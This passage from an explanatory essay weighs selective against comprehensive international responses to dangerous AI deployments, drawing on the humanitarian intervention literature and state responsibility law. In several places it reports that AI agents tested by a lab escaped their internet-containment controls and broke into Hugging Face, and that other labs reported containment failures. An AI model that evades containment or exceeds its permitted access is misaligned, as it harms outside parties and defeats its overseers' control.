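# Selective and comprehensive responses to dangerous AI deployments

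## What counts as a selective or a comprehensive response

When an AI system harms people outside the organisation that runs it, other states can respond in two broad ways. In a selective response, states, coalitions or companies decide case by case whether to act, usually because their own interests are at stake. A comprehensive commitment is a promise to apply the same rule to every case of a defined kind. It is made in advance, and any state can join.

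The argument over whether selective or comprehensive responses are better long predates concern about AI. Most of it comes from the debate on humanitarian intervention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* describes such intervention as military force against a state, without that state's consent, to stop extraordinary suffering for which its government bears some blame. In 1994 no outside force stopped the genocide in Rwanda, which killed nearly a million people in three months. In 1999 NATO went to war over Kosovo. Critics asked why there and not elsewhere, and Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, told the General Assembly that intervention had to be "fairly and consistently applied, irrespective of region or nation". The American international lawyer Lori Fisler Damrosch concluded in *The inevitability of selective response* that selectivity may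 be inevitable and possibly even preferable. Twenty years later, Crossley (2020) disagreed in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*.

The vocabulary of humanitarian intervention applies to AI better than its cases do. In the standard case, a government abuses its own people on its own territory, and the dispute is entirely about sending troops. With AI, a private company may have built the system, the victims may live in several other countries, and the company's own government may have known nothing about it. States also have many options short of sending troops.

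### Dangerous deployments

A dangerous deployment is a release or use of an AI system, civilian or military, that harms or seriously endangers people outside the organisation running it. The nearest official definitions are in *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. It separates an AI incident, in which the development, use or malfunction of a system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, in which the harm is only potential. The harms it lists include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A dangerous deployment can be either an incident or a hazard, but it must harm or seriously endanger outsiders. If a warehouse robot crushes an employee of the firm operating it, that is an OECD incident but not a dangerous deployment.

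Dangerous AI deployments vary widely. Suppose a company publishes a frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) in a form that anyone can copy and run, and fraudsters use it to empty pension accounts in a dozen countries. The company can't recall the copies. Or suppose an army lets an AI system pick targets, and the system mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. In this case, a state is plainly responsible for the harm.

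The real case involved AI agents, which are systems that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing internally got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. The model that did most of this was for internal research only, but the case still falls under the definition because the system's use affected people outside OpenAI. A rule limited to products on sale would not have covered it.

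### Four questions inside the word "selective"

People call a response selective for at least four reasons, and an arrangement can be selective in one way and comprehensive in another.

A rule may bind every state, a group of states, or no one. Most AI developers are companies, so a treaty usually binds them only through laws that their home states pass.

A trigger is the fact or decision that starts a response. A treaty could name a fact, such as deaths in another country from an AI-assisted attack, or it could leave the matter to a vote. Writers on intervention have tried for decades to define factual triggers. Michael Walzer's threshold is acts that shock the moral conscience of mankind, and the commission behind the Responsibility to Protect spoke of large-scale loss of life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such thresholds are inherently vague, since nobody can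 say how many violations are enough. A further difficulty with AI is that somebody has to notice the triggering fact. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, reported that an independent researcher had traced hostile activity by the agents back to May, two months before the breach that drew attention. A trigger that depends on a fact therefore needs verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

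A rule can be selective in which harms it covers, even if it is applied without exception. A treaty might cover only military systems, or only frontier models, and victims of anything else would get nothing from it, however badly they suffered. Broader coverage doesn't remove the problem. Some writers on intervention wanted a threshold of "human security", which includes threats to life, health and livelihood from any source. The encyclopedia objects that almost any widespread suffering would then qualify. Somebody would still have to choose among the qualifying cases.

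A central body might enforce the rule, or each member might enforce it on its own territory, or enforcement might be left to whoever volunteers. A volunteer would be a capable and motivated actor, meaning a state, coalition or company that has the means to respond and its own reason to do so. Enforcement is selective when a rule that binds everyone is applied in some cases but not in similar ones. This also happens in national legal systems. Damrosch contrasts American prosecutors, who have wide discretion over whom to charge, with the continental European principle that the state has a duty to prosecute all offenders.

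### Universal membership and uneven enforcement

The states that decide on a response can be far fewer than those that agree to carry it out. In the United Nations, the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists and may then impose sanctions or authorise force. All member states have agreed to carry out its decisions.

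The veto exists because any non-procedural decision needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of all five permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

Under the Responsibility to Protect, agreed at a UN summit in 2005, heads of state and government accepted that each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act together through the Security Council when a state manifestly fails to do so, but only "on a case-by-case basis" (summit text, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*).

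So every state accepted the same duty towards its own people, but the document left the response to any breach open. The Council could hardly have promised more, because it has no troops. The Charter's drafters expected members to place forces at its disposal, but those arrangements never came into operation. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the Council instead authorises peacekeeping missions, multinational forces or regional organisations to use force, so it depends on states to offer soldiers. Damrosch makes the same distinction about human rights law generally, arguing that there is no double standard in what the norms require or whom they bind, and that the complaint is about enforcement.

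A small group of states, by contrast, can adopt comprehensive rules for its own members. The European Union's AI Act applies in one bloc of 27 states. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the act as banning some uses outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, setting stricter requirements for riskier systems, and backing its legally binding rules with fines. A breach can occur even if no member government takes an interest in the victims. Regulators may still enforce the rules slowly or selectively. But the response is selective mainly in its membership, because people outside the bloc who are harmed by the same system have no comparable claim.

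| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Trigger | Harms covered | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | All UN members | A Council decision | Threats to the peace, breaches of the peace, aggression | All members for sanctions, volunteers for force |
| Responsibility to Protect | All states, politically | A state's manifest failure, then a Council decision | Four crimes | As for the Security Council |
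| EU AI Act | Those within the act's reach | A breach of the act | Risks that the act lists | Authorities in the EU |
| A state acting alone | Nobody | Its own decision | Whichever harms it chooses | Itself |

### The range of responses

"Response" also covers very different things. In rough order of severity, a state that objects to a deployment can choose among the following:

- Protest, in public or through diplomats. Damrosch treats publicity for violations as the first step towards more coercive measures.
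- A product ban at home. The state closes its own market, which needs no other state's agreement but does little about attackers who use the system from abroad.
- Export restrictions, which stop its firms from selling chips, software or computing services to the developer or the developer's country.
- Sanctions, such as freezing assets or cutting off trade more widely.
- Cyber operations, in which the state breaks into the computers running the system in order to disable it.
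- Armed force, for example a strike on a data centre.

The order is rough because severity depends on scale. Broad sanctions can easily do more damage than a cyber operation against one server, and Damrosch warns that economic pressure is diffuse and likely to hurt people who did nothing wrong. The UN Charter has a similar order. Article 41 lists measures without armed force, such as interrupting trade and communications, and Article 42 permits force only if the Security Council considers those measures inadequate. The drafters wrote of telegraph and radio, and cyber operations have no obvious place in their order. Some steps would also break the acting state's own obligations, such as those in a trade agreement. These steps may still be lawful as countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits a state to take to make another state stop a breach.

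Counting a wide range of measures as responses affects the choice between the two approaches, because states could be comprehensive about the mild measures and selective about the harsh ones. Every state could promise to condemn and investigate every dangerous deployment while promising nothing about force. Crossley argues that the older defences of selectivity were about military intervention and are much less persuasive once diplomacy, sanctions and aid also count as responses. She also distinguishes two meanings of consistency: treating similar cases similarly, and acting in line with principle, which may call for different measures in different places. A comprehensive commitment therefore doesn't require an identical penalty each time. For AI, the value of being comprehensive about mild measures depends largely on whether they achieve anything, since a promise to protest on behalf of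 every victim is easy to keep but may change nothing.

### The hospital example

Suppose that a firm in state A releases a model, and criminals use it to attack hospitals in two other countries, B and C. The attacks close as many wards and kill as many patients in B as in C. B is powerful because the firm wants to sell in its market, A's data centres need parts that it makes, and it has a capable cyber force. C has none of these advantages. B bans the product and restricts exports to the firm until the attacks on its own hospitals stop, but nobody acts on C's behalf.

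Several important facts remain open. If the firm gives in to B by withdrawing the model everywhere, C may gain protection that it could never have won alone. If the firm only blocks attacks on addresses in B, the criminals may turn to C. A's government may or may not have known of the danger, and A may or may not hold a veto in the Security Council. A treaty would not be enough to protect C. If A, B and C had all signed a ban on such releases and B enforced it only when its own hospitals suffered, C would have a legal complaint, but just as many of its patients would have died.

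B's conduct can meet some standards and fail others. A response is morally arbitrary if it treats like cases differently without a reason that could be defended to those affected, here the patients in C. Cases with equal harm may still differ in other relevant ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a justified intervention must meet other conditions, such as a reasonable chance of success, and a rescue of C might be less likely to succeed. A response is legitimate if those affected have good reason to accept it as rightful, whether or not it is lawful. It is effective if it stops the current harm or deters later harm. B's export limits could be effective and lawful, and patients in C might still have good reason to resent them.

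### What each kind of evidence can settle

Whether B owes anything to C is a moral and legal question that counting past crises can't answer. Moral and legal argument can't predict what B will do, however. Strategic models, which derive what actors with given aims would choose under stated assumptions, can show when keeping a promise to defend C would be in B's interest. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about the actors' motives and what they stand to lose.

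Comparative studies examine many crises to find which features go with a response, and their results depend heavily on what the researcher counts as one. Crossley cites Binder's analysis of humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004, in which UN agencies and humanitarian organisations responded to every crisis. When Binder counted only peacekeeping missions, economic sanctions and military intervention, he found a response in 20 of 27, so the record looks selective only by the narrower measure. Comparative studies can also test claims such as the moral hazard objection to reliable intervention, which holds that rebels take more risks when they expect a rescue. Crossley reports that some studies find this a poor explanation of events. These findings don't automatically transfer to AI, because software firms and rebel movements face different incentives.

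Histories of earlier dangerous technologies follow a few commitments over decades. A single success shows that states can keep a universal promise, but not how much of that success was due to the treaty and how much to circumstances that AI may lack, such as a cheap substitute for the dangerous product.

Only observed AI cases show how governments behave towards AI itself. They are few and recent, and their later effects are mostly still unknown. They also come disproportionately from places where someone could detect the harm and trace it to an AI system. If C's hospitals can't identify what attacked them, the attack goes unrecorded, and a tally of known cases will make the response to AI harms look more even than it is.

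## Whether selective response is morally arbitrary

When the patients in C complain that B did nothing for them, they could mean that B had a duty to rescue them whatever else it did, that B ignored them because of their race or religion, or that B could not rightly defend its own hospitals and leave theirs to the attackers. The American legal scholar Lea Brilmayer spent much of *What's the Matter with Selective Intervention?* (1995) separating complaints like these, because philosophers had paid the subject so little attention. By then the United States had fought Iraq over Kuwait and sent troops to Somalia and Haiti, but it had done little about Bosnia and had watched the genocide in Rwanda. Most Americans, she thought, felt no need to reconcile those decisions. People in other countries tended to look for a principle behind them, and even cynics who expected none often felt entitled to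 demand one.

### Complaints that are not about selectivity

A state can have a duty to rescue people even if it has never rescued anyone before. Brilmayer takes an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone walks past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. The walker obviously must wade in and get muddy, whether or not they have ever helped another child. Brilmayer doubts that many interventions resemble the pond, because they usually involve coercion, part of the local population resists, and the outcome is hard to predict. But she sets the example aside because the duty in it is unconditional, whereas a complaint about selectivity is conditional, for example, that if the United States was willing to fight in the Persian Gulf, it should also be willing to fight in Yugoslavia. Such complaints therefore matter only when a state has neither an absolute duty to act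 nor an absolute duty to stay out.

Brilmayer also sets aside the charge of bias. American law forbids the state to hand out benefits by race or religion, even benefits it had no duty to provide, so this charge does concern a pattern. She agrees that choosing whom to help on such grounds would be outrageous, and she thinks it undoubtedly happens sometimes. But she finds the charge too easy to make. Every intervention has supporters and opponents, and a critic can usually find a disfavoured group on one side or the other. In the case of Haiti, a critic could call the American hesitation racist because the victims were black, or the eventual intervention racist because the government it opposed was black. The charge also leaves out much of what people object to. If B neglects C because C buys very little from it, the patients in C still have a complaint, even though the decision had nothing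 to do with race or religion.

Brilmayer thinks the remaining complaint, that every foreign policy decision should rest on principle, demands too much. Governments constantly decide whom to trade with, lend to and accept as an ally. Other states aren't entitled to trade, loans or alliances, and few people think governments owe each rejected applicant a principled explanation.

### Why coercion is different

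Brilmayer's own argument starts from the contrast between intervention and trade. It has four steps:

1. Intervention usually violates another state's sovereignty and often endangers people there, so a state that intervenes needs a justification.
2. The justification can't be that intervening benefits the state that does it. It has to appeal to the interests or norms of the wider community.
3. A norm of this kind also covers other cases that fit its terms, so a state that relies on it once has a reason to act in comparable cases.
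4. If the state then ignores a comparable case, this weakens its justification for the original intervention.

The second step depends on distinguishing motive from justification. American interests explain much of why the United States fought Iraq, but they couldn't justify the war. The justification was that Iraq had broken a rule against aggression, which it had accepted by signing the UN Charter, and that the Security Council had approved the response. Brilmayer doesn't think the self-interest behind the war settles anything. A state can do the right thing for a bad reason, and critics could object to its motive even if it had only ever intervened once. If the United States had gone into Haiti merely to avoid looking inconsistent after Kuwait, its motives would be hard to call good or bad, but the pattern of its actions would have improved. She objects to citing a rule when it is convenient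 and dropping it when it isn't. In her phrase, a public norm "exerts a gravitational pull" on later decisions.

The fourth step seems less secure than the rest. Inaction in Bosnia could not change what Iraq had done to Kuwait, and it is hard to see why Kuwaitis should have had a weaker claim to help because Bosnians got none. *The issue of selectivity* (2011), a chapter in a book on insurrection and intervention, considers three ways in which neglect in one place might make an intervention elsewhere illegitimate. Selective enforcement might annul the treaties that oblige states to respect human rights. It might make the intervention unfair by comparison. Or the neglect might be a breach of duty that the intervention foreseeably causes, as when a state sends its only rescuers to one disaster and so abandons another it had a duty to attend. This last possibility is the easiest to accept, because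 the intervention then leaves the neglected people worse off. It is probably also the rarest, because most neglected crises would have been neglected anyway.

### When partial enforcement is worse than none

How far a norm extends to later cases depends on what makes it binding. Brilmayer illustrates this by ranking three possible worlds where states enforce a rule fully, partially, or not at all.

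For rules that rest on consent, she ranks full enforcement first, no enforcement second, and partial enforcement probably last. A state gives up some freedom of action under such a rule because other states give up the same freedom. It would hardly agree to obey if others could violate its rights with impunity, or if a great power enforced the rule only when its own interests were at stake. It might well prefer to have no rule and keep its freedom. On this reasoning, the justification for fighting Iraq was inconsistent with letting the United States choose which later aggressions to oppose, since no state would have consented to such an enforcer.

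For human rights, Brilmayer considers partial enforcement better than none. Most people think that governments must not massacre their subjects whether or not they ever agreed not to, so the duty doesn't depend on reciprocity. If the only aim is to protect people from abuse, stopping some massacres is better than stopping none. One objection is that selective enforcement breeds cynicism, which leads to more abuse in the long run. Brilmayer accepts that it breeds cynicism, but she doubts that this would lead abusers to commit more violations than they would with no enforcement at all.

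This concession is narrow, because few countries that intervene have done so only to protect human rights, and the United States isn't one of them. Brilmayer adds that a norm and its remedy can have different foundations. A government may be bound not to massacre its people even if it never agreed to that norm, but a particular tribunal's authority to judge it may still depend on its consent.

Brilmayer was writing about wars, and a rule against dangerous AI deployments could fall on either side of the distinction she draws. Suppose states agree to stop their firms from publishing any frontier model that has not passed a security test. Publishing an untested model isn't always wrong in itself, and many such models would do no serious harm. States would accept the restriction mainly because their competitors accepted it too. If the strongest members then enforced the test only against the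 firms of weaker members, the treaty would put those firms at a disadvantage, and the weaker members could reasonably prefer no treaty.

By contrast, using AI to shut down a hospital full of patients is wrong whether or not anyone signed a treaty against it, so protecting some hospitals is better than protecting none. The most plausible answer is therefore that AI rules are mixed. Those about testing, reporting and access to computing power are mostly bargains, and uneven enforcement can defeat their purpose. But most rules against killing people don't depend on a bargain, and they still save lives when enforced unevenly.

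Brilmayer's ranking for human rights depends on the assumption that the people whom nobody rescues are no worse off than before. This assumption rarely fails when a government abuses its own population, since the government cannot move a massacre to another country to escape vigilant neighbours. With AI it would have to be checked case by case, because criminals using a copied model can switch targets in an afternoon. If protecting B only moves the attacks to C, partial enforcement saves nobody overall and makes things worse for C.

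### The case for letting interested states act

Damrosch defends leaving responses to capable and motivated actors. She argues that such selective action is more morally justifiable than what she thinks is the realistic alternative, "doing nothing or doing too little". In her view, the resources belong to the states that commit them, so those states' preferences and values may have to determine where the resources go. She also argues that a government will probably lose domestic support for a costly operation unless its public sees an interest in it. Geography also matters because NATO had military bases close to Kosovo that it couldn't reproduce near every other crisis.

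This is a good argument against abolishing selective responses. On sanctions, Damrosch makes the related point that refusing to punish one violator because it isn't feasible to punish the others would be worse than punishing unevenly. But neither point shows that a state which helped one population owes no explanation to another that it doesn't help. Her chapter also doesn't test her prediction that interested interventions could well be more effective than "unrealistically altruistic ones". An interested state may stay longer, but it may also stop as soon as its own problem is solved, as B does.

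Another defence of selective response is that states have limited means. In Crossley's account of this literature, Jerome Slater and Terry Nardin argued in 1986 that the practical constraints on armed intervention are so severe that it can only be an exceptional remedy. Others treated intervention as a kind of charity, which nobody can claim as a right. Crossley replies that scarcity doesn't entitle states to use their resources as they like, since they should still use them where people need them most. She adds that international organisations, regional bodies and aid agencies can now share the work with states, often by cheaper means than war. She concludes that protection now looks more like a shared duty than a discretionary right.

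Her reply is more convincing about measures that need few resources than about those that need many. In the hospital case, many organisations could warn C, help it repair its systems or trace the attack, all without military force. Very few could make the firm in A withdraw its model. The change in expectations that she relies on is also disputed. *Libya and the Responsibility to Protect*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes the Responsibility to Protect as containing "no normative requirement of consistency", which fits the summit's promise to decide case by case.

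The international relations theorist Chris Brown goes further and doubts that consistency matters so much. In *Theses on Consistency and Intervention* (Duck of Minerva, 2011), written during the Libya crisis, he calls it a virtue but not the only one. People overlook faults in their friends that would upset them in their enemies. Many who supported force to expel Iraq from Kuwait had overlooked India's seizure of Goa or Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin, and Brown thinks those judgements are easily defensible on other grounds. He argues that never intervening is the only consistent policy, because the powerful can't act everywhere and no algorithm can determine which bad situations deserve attention. They share responsibility for atrocities they could have prevented, but he doesn't consider this a reason to be bystanders everywhere. He also considers mixed motives normal, because no state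 will risk its soldiers for altruistic reasons alone.

Brown's claim about never intervening is true only if consistency means acting in every case. Brilmayer asks only that a state rank cases by the reasons it gives for acting and respond in that order until its resources run out. A state could do that and still leave many people without help. Brown's point about algorithms is harder to answer, because any ranking requires judgement about facts that nobody can measure well.

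Brown's *Selective humanitarianism* (2003) had already defended inconsistency at length. According to Crossley, he and the philosopher Jennifer Szende both worry that decision-makers focused on meeting criteria will overlook what is particular to the case. Brown prefers Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular circumstances. Crossley accepts that rules restrict judgement, but she replies that they also make it possible to hold someone to account, whereas states relying on their own wisdom may be biased, badly informed or inexperienced, and others may not trust them as judges. This seems right about governments with a stake in the outcome. B's officials may sincerely believe that the attacks on their own hospitals were more serious.

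Szende also distinguishes four readings of the charge of inconsistency and finds that only some of them are objections to humanitarian intervention as a whole. She attributes much of the trouble to the practice's requirement that states intervene only for humanitarian reasons, when such reasons never occur alone and outsiders can hardly ever establish the real one. She takes this to be a general problem with applying norms of reasoning to collective agents. A cabinet has no single mind to inspect, since one minister may want to save patients and another to hurt a foreign competitor. This is a further reason to judge B by its pattern of action and its public justification, both of which outsiders can examine.

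Another argument concerns international order. Crossley reports Robert Pape's concern that an emerging practice of military intervention would erode the norm of state sovereignty. The strategist Edward Luttwak attacked Kofi Annan's call for consistency in *Kofi's Rule*, published in The National Interest. Crossley summarises his argument as being that there are so many candidates for intervention that a consistent policy would produce sprawling UN protectorates and end the independence of many states. Crossley replies that the Responsibility to Protect is narrow, leaves decisions on force to the Security Council, and suspends a state's authority only until its government resumes protecting people.

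Requiring Council approval protects sovereignty, but the veto brings back selectivity. Crossley can't easily have both the veto and consistent protection where force is concerned. The same problem would arise with AI. If any state could disable a foreign data centre whenever a model running there had seriously harmed its citizens, governments would have a pretext to attack their rivals' AI industries. Pape's and Luttwak's concern is a reason to restrict force to a few cases, but not to withhold technical help from C.

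Crossley gives a similar reply to the moral hazard objection, arguing that a commitment to protect people need not promise any party armed support. She also gives two positive arguments for consistency. States that apply a norm unfairly help to weaken it, and inconsistent protection leaves more people unprotected than consistent protection would. She is right about the second point, but she is comparing selective action with an ideal, while Damrosch compares it with inaction. Someone can accept both comparisons, support B's action, and still object that B left C out.

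### Whether any rescue is optional

Brilmayer assumes that a state is sometimes permitted to intervene but not required to. The philosopher Kieran Oberman denies this. Crossley quotes his claim that "states are required to wage the wars they are permitted to wage". If Oberman is right, there are no optional interventions for a state to choose among.

The abstract of *Bringing the myth to life*, a draft reply to Oberman, summarizes Oberman's argument about humanitarian intervention. The argument rests on what he calls the Cost Principle, which forbids a state to impose humanitarian costs on its citizens unless they already have a humanitarian duty to bear them. On this argument, cost can make a rescue impermissible but not optional. Suppose that rescuing people in C would cost each citizen of B a hundred dollars in lost trade. If the citizens have no duty to give up that much, B may not make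 them do so, and the rescue is impermissible. If they do have that duty, B must carry out the rescue.

The draft accepts the principle for the sake of argument and offers three cases in which a war might still be optional:

- **Voluntary contributions.** A war would cost more than citizens owe, but enough of them might give the rest freely. The state's duty to build up such support is then unclear.
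- **Uncertain costs.** Nobody can tell at the outset whether a war will stay below the limit of what citizens owe.
- **Two wars.** Either would be affordable alone, but both together would exceed the limit.

All three have counterparts in AI. Security researchers in B might volunteer to help C at no cost to anyone else. A cyber operation against servers in A might end in a day or start a long conflict. If hospitals in a fourth country were also under attack, B might be able to help that country or C, but not both. The draft claims only that Oberman needs further, contestable moral claims to rule out its cases, not that the cases are conclusive.

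Steinhoff, another philosopher, disputes the principle itself. A bomber pilot may justifiably kill bystanders while attacking a sufficiently important military target, but the bystanders have no duty to accept this and may defend themselves. So people can justifiably impose burdens on others who have no duty to bear them. The example works against a general version of the principle, but a defender of Oberman could still say that governments owe their own citizens more than pilots owe strangers. It therefore seems safest to treat Oberman's conclusion as true of rescues that require little sacrifice and unsettled for those that require a lot. If B could protect C's patients with almost no sacrifice, it is hard to call this optional, as in Singer's pond case.

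### Triage by principle and choice by interest

A state with limited means has to leave some people without help. Brilmayer accepts this and asks how it should choose. She would allow selectivity only when a state can explain it by how strongly its own justification for intervening applies to each case. She names four considerations:

- how much harm will occur if nobody acts,
- how likely action is to prevent it,
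- how certain it is that the action targets the party in the wrong,
- whether acting would make matters worse or cost more than the harm itself.

On this view, a state can treat two equally bad cases differently without being morally arbitrary if it could defend the difference to those affected. Being unable to save them would be an acceptable reason, but placing little value on them would not.

Pattison (2011), in *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention in Libya*, argues that selectivity can be a problem in an often overlooked way when a state faces several possible interventions, each permissible on its own. On this view, an intervention with a just cause can still be the wrong choice if the same forces could have saved more people elsewhere. Pattison focuses on saving the most lives for simplicity, but adds that states may also have to consider where they would do best by other moral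 standards, such as fighting within the laws of war. Oberman makes a related argument that people don't have to be utilitarians to object to a war because the money could have relieved poverty. If so, a government that picks the best of several military interventions may still have spent its money badly.

Principled triage is hard to apply. Damrosch asks whether, in the spring of 1994, the Security Council should have sent 5,000 troops to Rwanda or to the "safe areas" in Bosnia, where Muslims who had already suffered genocidal attacks were not safe. Her criteria are close to Brilmayer's, but she adds others, such as deterring future violations and a state's responsibility to follow through on earlier commitments. The size of a crisis can mean the number of people at risk or the number that a particular measure could save, and the two can differ greatly. A count of humanitarian emergencies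 in 1999 put North Korea first, with 6.7 million people in need, and Yugoslavia sixth, with 1.6 million. Ranking them by how many people military intervention could help would have given a completely different list.

These difficulties leave room for disagreement, which a government can use to disguise its interests. The likelihood of success is the easiest criterion to abuse. Damrosch is right that operations without domestic support tend to fail, so a lack of interest in C does lower the chance of rescuing it. But if B could cite its own indifference as the reason a rescue would fail, it could justify any self-interested choice as triage. A fair test would count obstacles outside B's control, such as the state of C's computers, and exclude B's unwillingness to try.

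Brilmayer allows self-interest some influence over a state's total spending. A state may limit its involvement as long as it spends what it has committed on the cases where intervention is most strongly justified. If it paid to intervene when its own interests were at stake, it can't later claim that it lacks the money for a case at least as strong. She admits that this becomes difficult when the budget changes or the number of crises doubles. Another difficulty arises if the earlier spending protected the state's own citizens. Crossley cites Pattison's view that duties to vulnerable foreigners can conflict with duties to one's own group, so what B spends on its own patients doesn't automatically set the standard for what it owes C's patients.

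### How far the comparison with police goes

Brilmayer argues that an enforcer with limited resources can still act on principle. No police force can enforce every law, and people accept that police attend to murders before parking offences, but hardly anyone concludes that officers may enforce the law only when they feel like it. She considers the objection that police have special duties because taxpayers employ them, and replies that this difference could support the opposite conclusion. Foreigners never hired the United States, so as a self-appointed enforcer it may owe their interests more respect.

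The comparison supports triage but does little to show that the neglected have a claim. American courts give the police wide latitude, and Brilmayer cites a 1973 Supreme Court decision in which a person had no standing to challenge a state's failure to enforce the law. Damrosch points out that prosecutors, despite their discretion, may not choose a defendant on an impermissible ground such as race. Domestic law thus offers some protection to people who object to being singled out for prosecution, but much less to those who object that the law wasn't enforced on their behalf. The patients in C have the second kind of complaint. It may still be a good moral complaint, but they can't base it on how American courts treat the victims of ordinary crime.

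Police also differ from intervening states in that they usually investigate crimes against other people, whereas B is a victim. B is more like a householder who chases burglars from his own door. In addition, a court decides guilt after an arrest, but a state that disables the wrong server has already done the damage. Damrosch warns that domestic comparisons can mislead because the world has no standing emergency force, and Crossley points out that domestic law is sometimes arbitrary too. The comparison with police would fit much better if a treaty gave an international body the job of responding to dangerous deployments. That body would have no hospitals of its own to protect first, and C could hold it to the task it had accepted.

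Both kinds of enforcer can produce unequal results for acceptable reasons. Serbs complained that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia prosecuted them unfairly. Damrosch answers that the tribunal also tried people for crimes against Serbs, and that any imbalance could reflect the greater number and intensity of crimes by Serbs or the Serbian authorities' refusal to cooperate. Similarly, if most AI sanctions fell on companies from one country, this could be because most frontier developers were there. To show that the pattern was arbitrary, critics would need to compare similar deployments.

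### What B owes the patients in C

B's domestic ban on the product is the easiest of its actions to defend. B decides what firms may sell on its territory, and on Brilmayer's account a decision within a state's discretion needs no public principle and sets no precedent. C can't reasonably complain that the ban serves B's interests, and C remains free to pass its own ban.

The restriction on exports is a less clear case. Refusing to sell parts to a firm looks like withholding any other trade privilege, unless B had promised to supply them. But B is also using the refusal as pressure, and it could increase that pressure. Suppose the firm holds out, A's government declines to intervene, and B either cuts off all the parts A's data centres need or breaks into the data centres to disable the model. Other services in A might fail as a result. B would then be coercing A and endangering people there,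 and it would need a justification that A and others could accept.

What B owes C after that depends on the justification B gives. B might say that no state may let its firms release tools that foreseeably close foreign hospitals. This principle covers C's hospitals as well as B's, so B would then need a reason based on triage to leave C out. It would have a good reason if C's computers were so old that withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the attacks, or if investigators couldn't tell whether the same model was involved. C's small market and lack of useful exports would not be good reasons to leave it out.

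B could instead say that every state may defend its own hospitals. This reply is a serious problem for Brilmayer's argument. She admits that some justifications might set no precedent, but her example is a supposed American right to impose its will on the world, which she dismisses as too self-serving to convince anyone. Self-defence is far more respectable, and every state can claim it, so B can invoke it consistently without ever rescuing C. B would only have to accept that C may defend itself in the same way, even against a firm based in B. C has no means of doing so, so this right may be of very little use to it.

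Self-defence allows B to stop the attacks on its own hospitals, but it doesn't obviously allow B to punish the firm afterwards or set rules for the whole industry. To do those things, B has to appeal to something like the broader principle, which also covers C. B also can't easily say that it lacks the resources to help C, because once the firm is negotiating, asking it to protect hospitals in both countries requires little more from B than asking it to protect B's own. If the extra burden really is that small, patients in C may have an unconditional claim to B's help, and they don't need an argument about selectivity.

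The patients in C have a more serious complaint if B accepts a settlement that blocks attacks only on addresses in B, knowing that the criminals will turn to C. By protecting itself, B would then help cause more deaths in C. The patients could fairly demand that B at least warn C before the settlement takes effect and press for a version that doesn't shift the attacks to C. A owes them more than B does in any case, because the firm operates under A's laws and A can order it to act without coercing another state.

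## What international law allows a state to do

A's power over the firm doesn't make A responsible for everything the firm does. Many of the harsher responses are lawful only against a state that has itself broken a rule, so B and C have to establish what A did wrong, which may be much less than what the criminals did.

### When a state answers for an AI system

The usual starting point is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

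Four of the grounds for attribution matter most for AI:

- An organ of the state acts, such as a ministry or an army.
- A company exercises public powers that the law has given it, for example by running border checks.
- A person or company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own.

An ordinary AI company's conduct could usually be attributed to a state only under the third ground, which is hard to meet. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It still declined to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the US government had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government that subsidises a developer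 or buys its models isn't responsible for how the developer releases them.

A government that has the power to stop AI deployments hasn't directed every deployment that it leaves alone. The US government has this power. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone, and they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

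Attributing an AI agent's conduct to a state is much easier when a public body operates the agent. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, listed organisations that had recently announced serious failures to contain AI agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. If one of the Institute's agents had broken into a hospital in another country, that country's government could have treated this as British conduct without proving that a minister ordered it.

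None of the articles mentions software. The South Korean law professor Lee Jae-min writes in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026) that regulators have generally treated AI as a tool and held humans responsible, and that this works only while AI stays within the boundaries people set. Loss of control may weaken state responsibility less than he suggests. Under Article 7, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and it would be odd if an army could escape responsibility because its software, rather than a soldier, had acted against instructions. This is an argument by analogy, though, and it establishes only that the act is attributable to the state. Some obligations also depend on purpose. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs, for example, requires coercion, and an agent that entered a foreign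 network by accident may not have coerced anyone.

### Failing to prevent harm

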